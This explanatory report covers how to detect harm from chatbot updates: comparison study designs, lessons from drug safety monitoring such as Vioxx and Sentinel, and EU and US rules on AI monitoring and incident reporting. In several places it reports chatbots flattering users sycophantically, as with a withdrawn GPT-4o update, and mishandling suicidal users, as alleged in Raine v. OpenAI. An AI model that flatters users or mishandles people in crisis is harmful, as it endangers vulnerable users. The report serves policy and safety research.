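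A study that ends after 30 days may record the pain and miss the benefit. Suppose an old version makes its most attached users 0.1 points lonelier for as long as they use it, while losing it makes them 0.5 points lonelier for one month. Over a year, the total effect on each of them is:

keeping the old version: 12 months × 0.1 = 1.2 point-months of loneliness

removing it: 1 month × 0.5 = 0.5 point-months of loneliness

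Removing the old version leaves users better off over the year, but a 30-day study would show only that it made them 0.4 points lonelier. The yearly total isn't enough to judge the removal either, because a few users might not get through the first month safely.

The effect of losing an AI companion also depends on what people do instead. *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, a blog post by benmtappin, describes an experiment in which people spent 15 minutes talking to the language model GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by about the same amount with GPT-3 as with the stranger, and did not fall in the other two groups. Losing a companion may therefore leave users lonelier if they sit alone instead, but may not if they talk to other people.

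Letting users go back to the old version might reduce the grief an update causes. De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update, and for about half of them the update made their companion cold. In that half, those who learned that they could go back rated their mourning at 39 out of 100, compared with 51 for those who could not. But people who imagined an update that changed nothing mourned more if they could go back (16, compared with 8), perhaps because the offer made them suspect a hidden change. Grief over a real update may differ from these ratings.

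MIT Media Lab research, summarised in the forum post *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, suggests that when a loss seems reversible, some users become stuck trying to restore the old personality. So the option to go back may comfort most people but prolong the grief of a few. It also keeps in use a version that the company may have good reason to withdraw, a dilemma OpenAI faced with GPT-4o.

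### Comparing users who get a change at different times

Companies often release an update in stages, and the people still waiting can serve as a comparison group. Suppose a company gives a warmer chatbot to one group of countries in March and to another in June. It surveys users in both groups in February and again in May:

| Share of users who are severely lonely | February | May | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
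| Countries updated in March | 4.0% | 5.0% | +1.0 |
| Countries updated in June | 3.5% | 4.2% | +0.7 |

Loneliness rose in both groups, so the update can't explain the whole rise. Difference-in-differences is a method that subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the updated group:

effect = (5.0 − 4.0) − (4.2 − 3.5) = 0.3 percentage points

Among 100 million users in the first group, that would be 300,000 more severely lonely people. The comparison relies on the parallel-trends assumption, which is that without the update, loneliness in the first group would have risen by the same 0.7 points as in the second. The groups can start at different levels.

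Nobody can observe whether loneliness would have changed by the same amount in both groups of countries without the update. If a recession had hit the first group in April, loneliness there might have risen by 0.9 points anyway, and the update's real effect would be only 0.1. Researchers can check whether the two groups moved in parallel during the year before the update. If they did, the assumption is more believable, but this can't prove it because the recession may have started after the update.

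The comparison becomes harder once the second group has the update. Researchers could compare the second group with the first, where nothing new is happening, but if the update's harm is still growing in the first group, subtracting that growth will understate the harm in the second. Using a third group that waits until September for the update would avoid this problem.

Drawing lots for the order in which groups get the change makes it much more plausible that their outcomes would otherwise have followed parallel trends, and makes the rollout close to a controlled trial. This works best with many small groups, such as cities. An election or a heatwave can affect everyone in a country at once, so ten million users in two countries are in some ways closer to two observations than to ten million.

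OpenAI created a rougher comparison by accident when it gave GPT-4o back to subscribers but not to free users. Subscribers differ from free users in many ways, but the method allows for differences that stay constant. Researchers would have to compare all subscribers with all free users, because the subscribers who went back to GPT-4o were the most attached to it. Subscribers may also have been recovering from a bigger shock than free users, which would break the parallel trends that the method assumes.

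### Did Replika users get worse after joining?

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, used difference-in-differences to study what happened when people started using Replika. They collected posts by Reddit users who had written phrases such as "my Replika", covering the year before and the year after each user's first post in a Replika forum. They compared these users with people who posted in forums about chatbots such as ChatGPT, voice assistants such as Alexa, or films and cute animals.

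These groups differ, so the researchers matched people who had posted about equally often, used similar words and shown similar signs of distress in the year before. They dropped users without a good match, which left 1,984 Replika users and between 5,657 and 6,770 people in each comparison group.

The share of posts that software classified as expressing loneliness rose by roughly 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points more among Replika users than in the comparison groups. For suicidal thoughts, the extra rise was roughly 0.6 to 1.4 points. Signs of depression and stress also increased more. But Replika users also wrote more about other people, which the researchers regard as a good sign. Interviews with 18 users of companion apps gave mixed results too. One user no longer saw the need for friends, and another had used a chatbot to rehearse a conversation with a friend.

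This is better evidence than a single survey, because it compares people with their own past. The researchers also report that trends were parallel before people joined. But if someone's marriage ends in May and she starts using Replika in June, her posts will be lonelier afterwards whatever Replika does. Matching on the whole previous year may barely reflect the break-up. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't fully account for outside events that affect people at different times.

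The results may also partly reflect a change of topic. The software looked for language typical of forums such as r/lonely and r/SuicideWatch, and the researchers collected users' entire posting histories. People discuss loneliness far more in a Replika forum than in a film forum, so joining the Replika forum could raise someone's score even if she felt no worse.

Luka's removal of erotic role-play in February 2023 could also account for some of the apparent harm from using Replika. The researchers identified Replika users from posts made since January 2023, and some people probably posted in a Replika forum for the first time to protest against the removal. The analysis would treat these existing users as people who had just started using Replika. The researchers could check for this by repeating the analysis without anyone whose first post dates from February or March 2023.

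### Following one group over many weeks

Sometimes a company changes the product for everyone at once, leaving nobody to compare. Researchers can then use an interrupted time series, in which they measure the same outcome many times before and after the change. They extend the earlier trend and check whether the outcome departs from it:

effect in a given week = observed share − share predicted by the earlier trend

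Suppose the share of users with severe loneliness rises steadily from 3.0% to 3.4% over the 20 weeks before an update, then at the same pace to 3.8% over the next 20 weeks. The update did not change the trend, but the average is 3.2% before it and 3.6% after, so anyone comparing only the averages would wrongly attribute a rise of 0.4 points to the update. If the share had instead jumped to 3.7% in the first week after the update, when the trend predicted 3.42%, the difference of 0.28 points would need an explanation.

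A jump in harm after an update might have another cause, such as a celebrity's suicide or the start of term in the same week. Frequent updates make the cause harder to identify, because measuring the effect of each one requires some weeks before and after it without other changes. OpenAI retired the GPT-5.1 models on 11 March 2026, 26 days after GPT-4o, so a study of the 30 days after GPT-4o's retirement would also include the GPT-5.1 retirement. Comparing trends before and after an update also works badly for slow harms, which change the trend gradually, without a clear jump.

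A change that the company later reverses provides better evidence, because a coincidence would have to happen twice. If distress in the Replika forums rose in February 2023 and fell again after Luka restored the old version on 24 March, few other causes would explain both the rise and the fall. The 2024 analysis stopped at the end of February and the later one in early March, so neither covers the period after the reversal. Extending the data to the end of April would take little work.

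### What an outage can reveal

An outage takes a chatbot away from people at a moment they didn't choose, which avoids the self-selection in a study of people who decide to quit. If the outage hits only one region, researchers can compare users there with users elsewhere. They could check whether the affected users sent more messages to friends during the outage, or whether the programmers among them produced worse code.

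But outages usually last hours, which is too short to change anyone's friendships or skills. Many users will open a rival chatbot. The timing may not be random either, since heavy demand can cause an outage, and demand may peak just before exams, when students are already anxious. An outage also shows the effect of having no chatbot rather than a different version.

### Outcomes that the change should not affect

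Researchers can look for hidden confounding by measuring something the update could not plausibly have changed. Suppose complaints about emotional distress rise by 20% in the month after an update makes a chatbot warmer. If complaints about billing rise by 15% in the same month, most of the rise in distress complaints probably comes from something other than the update, such as more users or a more visible complaint button. Relative to billing complaints, distress complaints rose by only about 4% (1.20 / 1.15 = 1.04).

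The comparison works only if the same outside influences affect both outcomes. Billing complaints would not show that a sad news event had upset people, so researchers would need another measure of mood, for example among users of a rival chatbot that had not changed.

Events from before a product existed are especially useful, because the product can't have affected them. The Stanford team could ask its participants how lonely they had been at school. If those who now use Character.AI for companionship were already lonelier than the other participants at 15, years before the app existed, companion chatbots can't have caused that earlier difference. How people feel today may affect their memories of school, so records from the time would be better.

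## How do drug and device regulators watch for harm after release?

Medical researchers have spent decades trying to separate the harm a product causes from illness that would have happened anyway. Companies must test a new drug in controlled trials before selling it, but regulators expect those trials to miss some harms. Usually only a few thousand people take part, often for months rather than years, and researchers tend to leave out pregnant women and people with several illnesses. By the rule of three, if none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular harm, the true risk could still be as high as 1 in 1,000.

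Regulators keep collecting evidence after a drug goes on sale. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues) traces the US system to the deaths of more than 100 people who took Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine sold without any safety testing. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence of safety before sale. In 1962 it made drug companies report adverse reactions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

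### Reports of side effects

Doctors and patients can also voluntarily report medical problems to the FDA without having to prove that a drug caused them. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* distinguishes an adverse event, which is any medical problem that follows use of a medicine, from an adverse reaction, which someone has reason to suspect the medicine caused. Collecting reports of adverse events lets regulators discover unforeseen effects, but many of the reports describe coincidences.

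A raw count of reports means little, because a popular drug attracts more of them. Analysts instead use disproportionality analysis, which checks whether a symptom makes up a larger share of the reports about one product than of the reports about others. Suppose a chatbot company collected reports in the same way. Of 1,000 reports about one version, 30 mention sleeplessness, compared with 50 of 5,000 reports about the other versions:

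reporting ratio = (30 / 1,000) / (50 / 5,000) = 3% / 1% = 3

By a common rule of thumb in drug safety, this counts as a signal if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and a chi-squared test (which measures how far the numbers depart from what chance would produce) gives at least 4. Here the test gives about 25, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A signal is a reason to investigate but does not establish that the product did harm.

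The ratio also doesn't mean that users of this version are three times as likely to lose sleep. If 10 million people used it and another 10 million used the other versions, the company received 3 reports of sleeplessness per million users of this version and 5 per million users of the others. The ratio is high only because this version attracted far fewer complaints about everything else. The ratio can also miss harm, because a version that tripled every kind of complaint would have a ratio of 1.

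Publicity can create a signal without any change in users' health. Suppose the company had 980 reports about the version, of which 10 mentioned sleeplessness, about the same share as for other versions. A television programme then links the version to sleeplessness, and 20 more users who had slept badly write in. Now 30 of the 1,000 reports mention sleeplessness, which gives a ratio of 3.

Duplicate reports can do the same, for example when a patient, a doctor and a lawyer all report one case. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* describes software that the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden uses to find reports with suspiciously similar patients, drugs and events.

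News coverage of chatbots has the same weakness as voluntary reports. Mengesha and colleagues cite a survey in which the share of US adults who had used a chatbot for health information doubled to 32% between 2024 and 2025. Over the same period, the number of news reports they found of chatbots mishandling suicidal users rose almost tenfold. Growth in use probably explains only part of that rise, and more interest from journalists may explain some of the rest.

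A 2006 review of 37 studies by Hazell and Shakir found that a median of 94% of side effects were never reported to regulators. This distorts the ratio because the share that goes unreported differs between products and symptoms.

Even so, reports can reveal harm. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) describe one example. Doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Researchers then analysed reports in VAERS, the US vaccine reporting system, and found that the increased risk seemed to be limited to younger men. Dai and colleagues think an analysis by age and sex could have identified this group sooner.

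### Vioxx and the heart attacks nobody could pick out

Voluntary reports work worst when a drug causes more of an illness that is already common. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and many older patients took it for arthritis. When one of them had a heart attack, the doctor had little reason to suspect the painkiller.

A trial of 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, published in 2000, gave an early warning about Vioxx. About 0.4% of patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. But the trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether Vioxx had raised the risk or naproxen had lowered it. Vioxx's maker, Merck, argued that naproxen had protected patients' hearts, and the drug stayed on sale for almost four more years.

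A later trial did have a placebo group. Merck wanted to know whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel, and it randomly assigned 2,586 people to the drug or a placebo. Bresalier and colleagues reported the results for the heart and circulation in 2005:

| | Vioxx | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,287 | 1,299 |
| Patients with a heart attack, stroke or similar event | 46 | 26 |
| Events per 100 patients per year | 1.50 | 0.78 |

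The drug roughly doubled the risk, adding about seven events a year for every 1,000 patients. Merck withdrew it in September 2004, after tens of millions of people had taken it. Graham and colleagues estimated in 2005 that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 additional cases of serious heart disease in the United States. That estimate is rough because they applied the risks from trials to patients outside them.

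Vioxx shows that a large harm can go unnoticed when the illness it causes is already common, as a rise in depression among chatbot users could. It also shows that a trial can detect a harm it was not designed to find, as long as someone records the right events. Merck ran the trial to study the drug's effects on the bowel, but a committee checked every suspected heart attack. The case is weaker evidence that harms can take a long time to develop, although people often cite it for that. The first report of the trial said that the risk rose only after 18 months, but a correction in 2006 withdrew that statement.

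### Searching health records

In 2007, partly because of Vioxx, Congress told the FDA to build a system that looks for harm without waiting for reports. That system, Sentinel, covers the records of many millions of patients. Insurers and health systems keep their own data but store it in a common format. The FDA sends them all the same program, and they run it and send back mostly totals. The FDA can then compare people who started one drug with similar people who started another, and it knows how many took each.

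Such comparisons can still be confounded, because patients who are prescribed different drugs may already differ in their risk. They also miss harm that never leads to treatment. In March 2020 the FDA put its strongest warning on the asthma and allergy drug montelukast because of reports of psychiatric effects, including suicide. A Sentinel study had not found more depression or self-harm among people taking montelukast than among people using inhaled steroids. But insurance records would not show agitation or nightmares unless the patient saw a doctor about them.

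The FDA acted despite the reassuring study partly because people with hay fever had other safe drugs. A chatbot company that gets worrying reports about an update is often in a similar position, because it can go back to the previous version and most users would lose little.

### Agreeing on software changes in advance

A drug stays the same molecule while it is on sale, but makers of medical software want to keep improving their products. They ordinarily need new permission from the FDA for each significant change. A predetermined change control plan lets them get permission for a set of future changes at once. Covington (2026) reports that the first plans appeared as early as 2020, before Congress authorised them.

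The current rules are in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), final guidance for devices that use AI. In this plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and introduce each one, and assesses their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The guidance also explains when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

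For example, the maker of software that looks for strokes in brain scans might plan to retrain it every six months on scans from new machines. The plan could say that the maker will test each new version on the same 2,000 scans, which it never uses for training, and release the version only if it finds at least 95% of the strokes. If the maker wants the software to look for tumours too, it has to go back to the FDA, because the plan doesn't cover that change.

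A plan like this might have stopped HH, the sycophantic version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, but only if the plan had included a test for sycophancy. If it had contained only the tests OpenAI was running, the company could have released HH with the regulator's approval. Such a plan is useful because someone outside the company reads the list of tests beforehand and can ask what is missing.

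### What the FDA has said about generative AI

Generative AI, which writes text or makes images, is harder to fit into these rules. The FDA's advisers met on 6 November 2025 to discuss its use in products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition, according to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025). The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that the chair said at the start that the committee would not focus on widely available AI tools. So the advice was not aimed at ChatGPT, though many people use it to talk about their mental health.

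The FDA has not yet authorised a generative AI product for a mental health condition. In *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, a page on an app maker's website, Moen (2026) checked the agency's list in September 2026 and found none among 1,614 authorisations of devices that use AI.

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises it. The FDA is considering whether to judge risk by how independently the software acts and how badly a wrong answer could hurt someone. After release, makers might periodically repeat their tests, have clinicians review a sample of cases, and watch for declining performance.

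The agency also asks how makers should handle changes they did not make. For example, a therapy app may run on another company's language model, and an update to that model can suddenly change how the app behaves. Change control plans are one option for managing anticipated changes. Depending on the change, a maker might only have to document it internally, or might need authorisation first.

The FDA asks whether it could sometimes accept more uncertainty before release in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the agency has offered a similar trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice. That reluctance seems sensible to the extent that monitoring is unproven, because if monitoring can't detect the harm in question, the FDA would give up evidence before release and get nothing in return. Lenz adds that existing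 rules require new checks when a maker changes a device's design, whereas generative AI may drift without any distinct change.

None of this is policy yet. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says it is for discussion only and does not address whether the agency would need new legal powers. By the time RAPS's *GenAI* was published, the paper had drawn more than 500 comments, which gave competing advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. It also asks the FDA to leave out software that does not meet the legal definition of a medical device, which would exclude most ordinary chatbots, though other laws may apply to them.

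### How far does the comparison with chatbots hold?

Frequent updates are the biggest problem for anyone copying drug safety methods. Reports about a drug can accumulate for years, but a chatbot version may be in use for only weeks. If a company received 250 reports a month, it would need four months to collect the 1,000 in the example, and by then it might have released several newer versions. Pooling versions would give more reports but weaken the signal. If one version in four had a reporting ratio of 3, the rest had a ratio of 1, and each drew the same number of reports, the pooled ratio would be only 1.5, below the usual threshold.

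Chatbots also have no prescriber. A doctor who prescribes a drug knows why the patient needs it, can avoid giving it to someone at special risk, and may notice if the patient gets worse. Nobody does this when a man with bipolar disorder uses ChatGPT. Sentinel can compare two painkillers because the prescription and the heart attack appear in the same patient's records, whereas this man's insurer has no record of his chatbot use and OpenAI has no record of his diagnosis.

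In other ways a chatbot company is much better placed than a drug regulator. It knows how many people used each version, when and for how long, whereas a drug regulator often can't tell whether a patient took the pills. It could automatically attach the exact version to every report, so users wouldn't need to know which one they had. With this data, it could calculate reports per million users instead of relying on the reporting ratio. It could also follow up a signal by randomly assigning users to the suspect version or the previous one, unless it already had good evidence of harm.

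### Proposals to copy drug safety for chatbots

Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024) drew on drug safety monitoring to propose ways to track AI systems after release. Later proposals differ mainly in who would collect reports of harm.

Dai and colleagues want anyone affected by an AI system, including users' relatives, to be able to report a bad experience. Whoever runs the reporting scheme would analyse the reports together and decide what pattern should trigger action. Dai and colleagues suggest that reports of dangerous sycophancy in ChatGPT, for example, could lead to a rollback. Users' posts on X served this purpose informally in April 2025, but the researchers note that OpenAI made no comparable public response to accounts on Reddit of people developing spiritual delusions over weeks.

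Dai and colleagues insist on analysing reports together because some complaint systems don't. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond, but they know of no enforcement or legislation that has come from analysing the complaints together. A chatbot company could similarly reply kindly to every distressed user without noticing that half of them had written in the same week.

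Gailmard and colleagues propose requiring AI developers to report a narrow set of severe events to the government and letting users and other companies report voluntarily. Starting narrowly would keep regulators from being overwhelmed by trivial reports. The FDA began Sentinel with a limited range of events for similar reasons. But a narrow list would leave out slow harms such as loneliness and lost skills, and developers can report only the events they hear about.

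Doctors hear about some of the others. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues propose that clinicians file brief reports of suspected chatbot-related episodes and invite patients to donate their transcripts. Researchers would ideally link these to later hospital admissions, changes in medication and self-harm. This would combine records that insurers and chatbot companies now hold separately. Morrin and colleagues accept that it would need informed consent, secure storage and strict limits on access, because few records are more sensitive.

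They hope to move the debate "from anecdotes to denominators". Case reports alone won't do that, because clinics see only people who seek help, and someone would still have to find out how many similar patients use chatbots without trouble. For example, *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use (2026)* analysed 185 accounts of harm, 95 from the people affected and 90 from friends, partners or relatives. All of these people had volunteered because they believed a chatbot had done harm.

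The American Medical Association has urged Congress to require ongoing safety monitoring and adverse event reporting for mental health chatbots, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AMA urges lawmakers to implement stronger safeguards for AI chatbots*. Researchers writing for Stanford HAI called for a trusted third party to evaluate these chatbots in a response to the FDA.

In *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (Psychiatric Times, 2025), Frances and Ramos go furthest, treating the whole process of drug regulation as a template, including randomised trials before release. They acknowledge that their evidence of harm is anecdotal. They also complain that the FDA's existing process is so slow that chatbots are obsolete by the time they are certified, which is a strong objection to their own proposal. A year-long trial of every update would make the delay worse and hold back safety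 fixes too. They also call for continuous monitoring and public reporting, which wouldn't delay updates.

### Would companies report honestly?

Dai and colleagues expect some users of a reporting system to send false or exaggerated reports, as happens when crowds flood a product with bad reviews, and many others not to bother reporting. A company that runs its own system can ignore the results or keep them private. An independent organisation is freer to publish but has to raise money every year, and several similar projects have shut down.

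Mandatory reporting can also penalise the most careful company. Suppose two chatbots each harm 1,000 people a year. One company searches hard for harm and reports 400 cases, and the other barely looks and reports 20. Newspapers would probably call the first chatbot twenty times as dangerous, and lawyers would have 400 cases to start from. Regulators could reduce this problem by specifying how companies must search and auditing a sample of conversations from each.

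Gailmard and colleagues recommend protecting people who report incidents. In US aviation, pilots who report a safety incident to a system run by NASA get some immunity from penalties. Adapting this to chatbots would need care, because pilots are usually admitting their own mistakes, while a chatbot company would be reporting an injury to a customer. A rule could protect employees, doctors and users who report in good faith, and stop lawyers from using the report itself as an admission of fault. The injured person could still sue over what the product did.

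## What does the law require when an AI product in use is changed?

No major law in the European Union or the United States requires a company to study how an ordinary update to a general chatbot affects users, either before or after release. Some rules require tests of the model. Others require monitoring, reports of serious incidents, or compensation for people injured by a product. Many of these rules don't cover products like ChatGPT, and some of the strictest don't apply yet. The FDA's change control plans cover only medical devices, and US research ethics rules cover studies rather than product launches.

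### Which products does the EU's AI Act cover?

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, applies its most detailed duties to "high-risk" systems. These include software that ranks job applicants or grades students, and AI safety components in products such as lifts. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A general assistant such as ChatGPT therefore normally falls outside the category, whatever people use it for.

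Software that detects emotions can also be high-risk, but the definition covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face or voice. A chatbot that infers sadness from typed messages doesn't qualify.

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days before that date, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The articles on monitoring and incident reporting are in a different chapter, which was not postponed. But they cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply until the later dates, so in practice neither duty applies until then.

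Systems already on the market by then stay exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could keep selling an old recruitment tool unchanged for years without taking on the new duties. All of them would apply at once after a major redesign, even one meant to make the tool safer.

### When does a company have to test a change first?

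If a change to a high-risk system is a "substantial modification", the provider must assess the system again before releasing the new version. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and its original assessment covers retraining every three months on recent applications. The retraining needs no new assessment, but adapting the software to recommend which employees to dismiss does. The definition of a substantial modification doesn't depend on whether anyone was harmed, so a planned retraining that led the software to treat some applicants badly would not meet it for that reason alone. The company would still have to correct the software under other parts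 of the Act.

Separate rules cover the most advanced general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. These rules took effect on 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. Providers must evaluate their models, reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the code.

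Under the code, a company must update its risk assessment if it has reason to believe that its grounds for calling the risks acceptable no longer hold. Further training that materially changes how a model tends to behave is one such reason. If the company makes the change deliberately, it must finish updating the assessment before releasing the changed model.

This probably would not have stopped HH, the sycophantic update of April 2025. The code requires companies to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. It mentions public mental health only as an example of what else to consider. A systemic risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A company could argue that flattery does not meet this test, since Williams and colleagues produced manipulative flattery in a small model. A regulator could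 reply that a more capable model flatters more persuasively and reaches far more people. Even if the regulator won that argument, the company might satisfy the code with offline evaluations alone, without any information about users' lives.

The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms and search engines, comes closer to covering effects on users. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI had until the end of November to comply, according to Stanciuc's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026).

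Services with this status must assess their risks every year and before introducing any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. These risks include serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. The services must also reduce the risks they find, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. An outside team might therefore be able to run an outcome study that the company had not done.

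Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation's duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. It is therefore unclear whether they cover a long conversation about a break-up in which ChatGPT never searches the web. The company is also the first to judge whether a change is critical, and OpenAI expected the April 2025 update to be subtle. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect the Commission's supervision to settle many such questions over the coming months.

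California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish a report when they release a new model or a substantially modified version. The biggest developers must also summarize their assessment of catastrophic risks in the report, but they don't have to assess whether the new version makes users lonelier or more dependent.

### Who has to look for harm, and who has to report it?

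The European Commission's *Article 72*, the monitoring duty in the AI Act, requires providers of high-risk systems to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on performance for as long as the system is in use. Providers therefore cannot just wait for complaints. But the Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, so a provider could monitor a tutoring program's accuracy closely and never find out whether students could still work without it. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, and could use it to ask for evidence about the people affected.

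Reporting duties differ mainly in which harms count:

| Rule | What companies must report | Deadline | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Deaths and serious harm to health linked to a high-risk system | 10 days for a death, 15 for other serious harm to health | In practice from December 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Deaths and serious mental or physical harm linked to one of the most advanced models | 10 days for a death, 15 for other serious harm to health | Now, for companies that signed |
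| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents", mostly tied to catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Since January 2026 |
| California's SB 243 | The number of referrals to crisis services, and procedures for handling suicidal thoughts | Once a year | From July 2027 |

Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the reporting deadline is counted from when the provider, or an organisation using its system, becomes aware of the incident. The provider must then investigate, and must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could obscure the cause. This matters for chatbots because a company that quickly replaces a faulty version may destroy the best evidence of what went wrong.

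The code of practice is the only rule in the table that already requires reports when a general chatbot seriously harms one user. It covers indirect harm and cases where the company has good reason to suspect a link. Companies must also look for incidents in news stories, police reports, social media and research, and tell users how to report them. They must submit a first report, update it every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Commission has published a form for these reports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The reports go to regulators, so the public may never learn how many are filed.

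SB 53 almost never covers harm to individual users. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack by an AI acting without meaningful human oversight. If HH had raised the suicide rate among ChatGPT's users by 10%, it would have caused about 62 deaths in five days. SB 53 would probably not have required a report, because the deaths would have followed separate conversations rather than a single incident.

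SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, addresses harm to individuals. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, with exceptions for some products, such as customer service bots. Since January 2026, operators have needed a procedure for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicide and self-harm. Operators' annual reports will show how often each chatbot referred someone to a crisis service. That number can rise without any rise in distress, and companies don't have to break it down by version, so it can't show whether an update caused more distress.

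The law also requires operators to measure suicidal thoughts with "evidence-based methods", but doesn't specify any. The reports would be much more useful if California asked for prevalence figures, measured with a fixed method before and after each major update. Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts, but it doesn't require an annual count.

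Privacy law can make monitoring harder. The EU treats health data as especially sensitive and restricts its use. The July 2026 regulation lets AI companies process such data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias, but this permission doesn't cover looking for users in distress. To use health data for that purpose, a company would need another legal basis, such as explicit consent.

### What have US authorities demanded?

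In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they measure, test and monitor the negative effects of companion chatbots, especially on children and teenagers. The recipients included OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI's developer and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The questions cover the periods before and after release, which makes them unusually relevant to updates. But the orders require companies only to describe what they do, not to measure anything, so a company that had never studied its users could comply by saying so.

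In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general went further and wrote to AI companies asking for pre-release tests for sycophantic and delusional replies, independent audits, recall procedures, and direct notice to users who had received harmful replies. These requests would cover much of what was missing in April 2025. A letter can't create a legal duty, but it makes it harder for a company to claim later that nobody had warned it.

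*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The suits were brought by the same lawyers and share much of their text, so they are closer to one argument made in eight courts than to eight independent findings. Many of the claims resemble those that states had made against Meta, which settled in August.

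### Can injured users claim damages in Europe?

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defects, even if they were not careless. Compensation covers "medically recognised" psychological harm as well as physical injury. Someone whose chatbot contributed to a psychotic episode might have a claim, but someone who became somewhat lonelier or lost some programming skill would not.

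Under the older rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it first sold the product. The directive removes this defence if the defect comes from an update under the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers keeps control of it throughout. If an update is a substantial modification, the changed product also counts as newly placed on the market, which could bring older chatbots under the new rules.

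A claimant must still prove the injury, the defect and the link between them. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link that seems likely but is excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons. These rules could help a claimant who has a transcript but does not know how the company trained the model.

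The biggest uncertainty is whether a bad answer counts as a defect. According to the directive's introduction, information is not a product, so a publisher is not liable under the directive for a mistake in an e-book. A chatbot company could argue that its answers are information too. A claimant could reply that the defect is in the software, which OpenAI trained in a way that made it flatter people. Courts have not yet decided the question.

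### What do the lawsuits against OpenAI allege?

The best known case is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued in August 2025, alleging that OpenAI had compressed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into a week to launch before Google. They later also alleged that OpenAI had twice weakened its written rules on how ChatGPT should respond to talk of suicide, most recently in February 2025.

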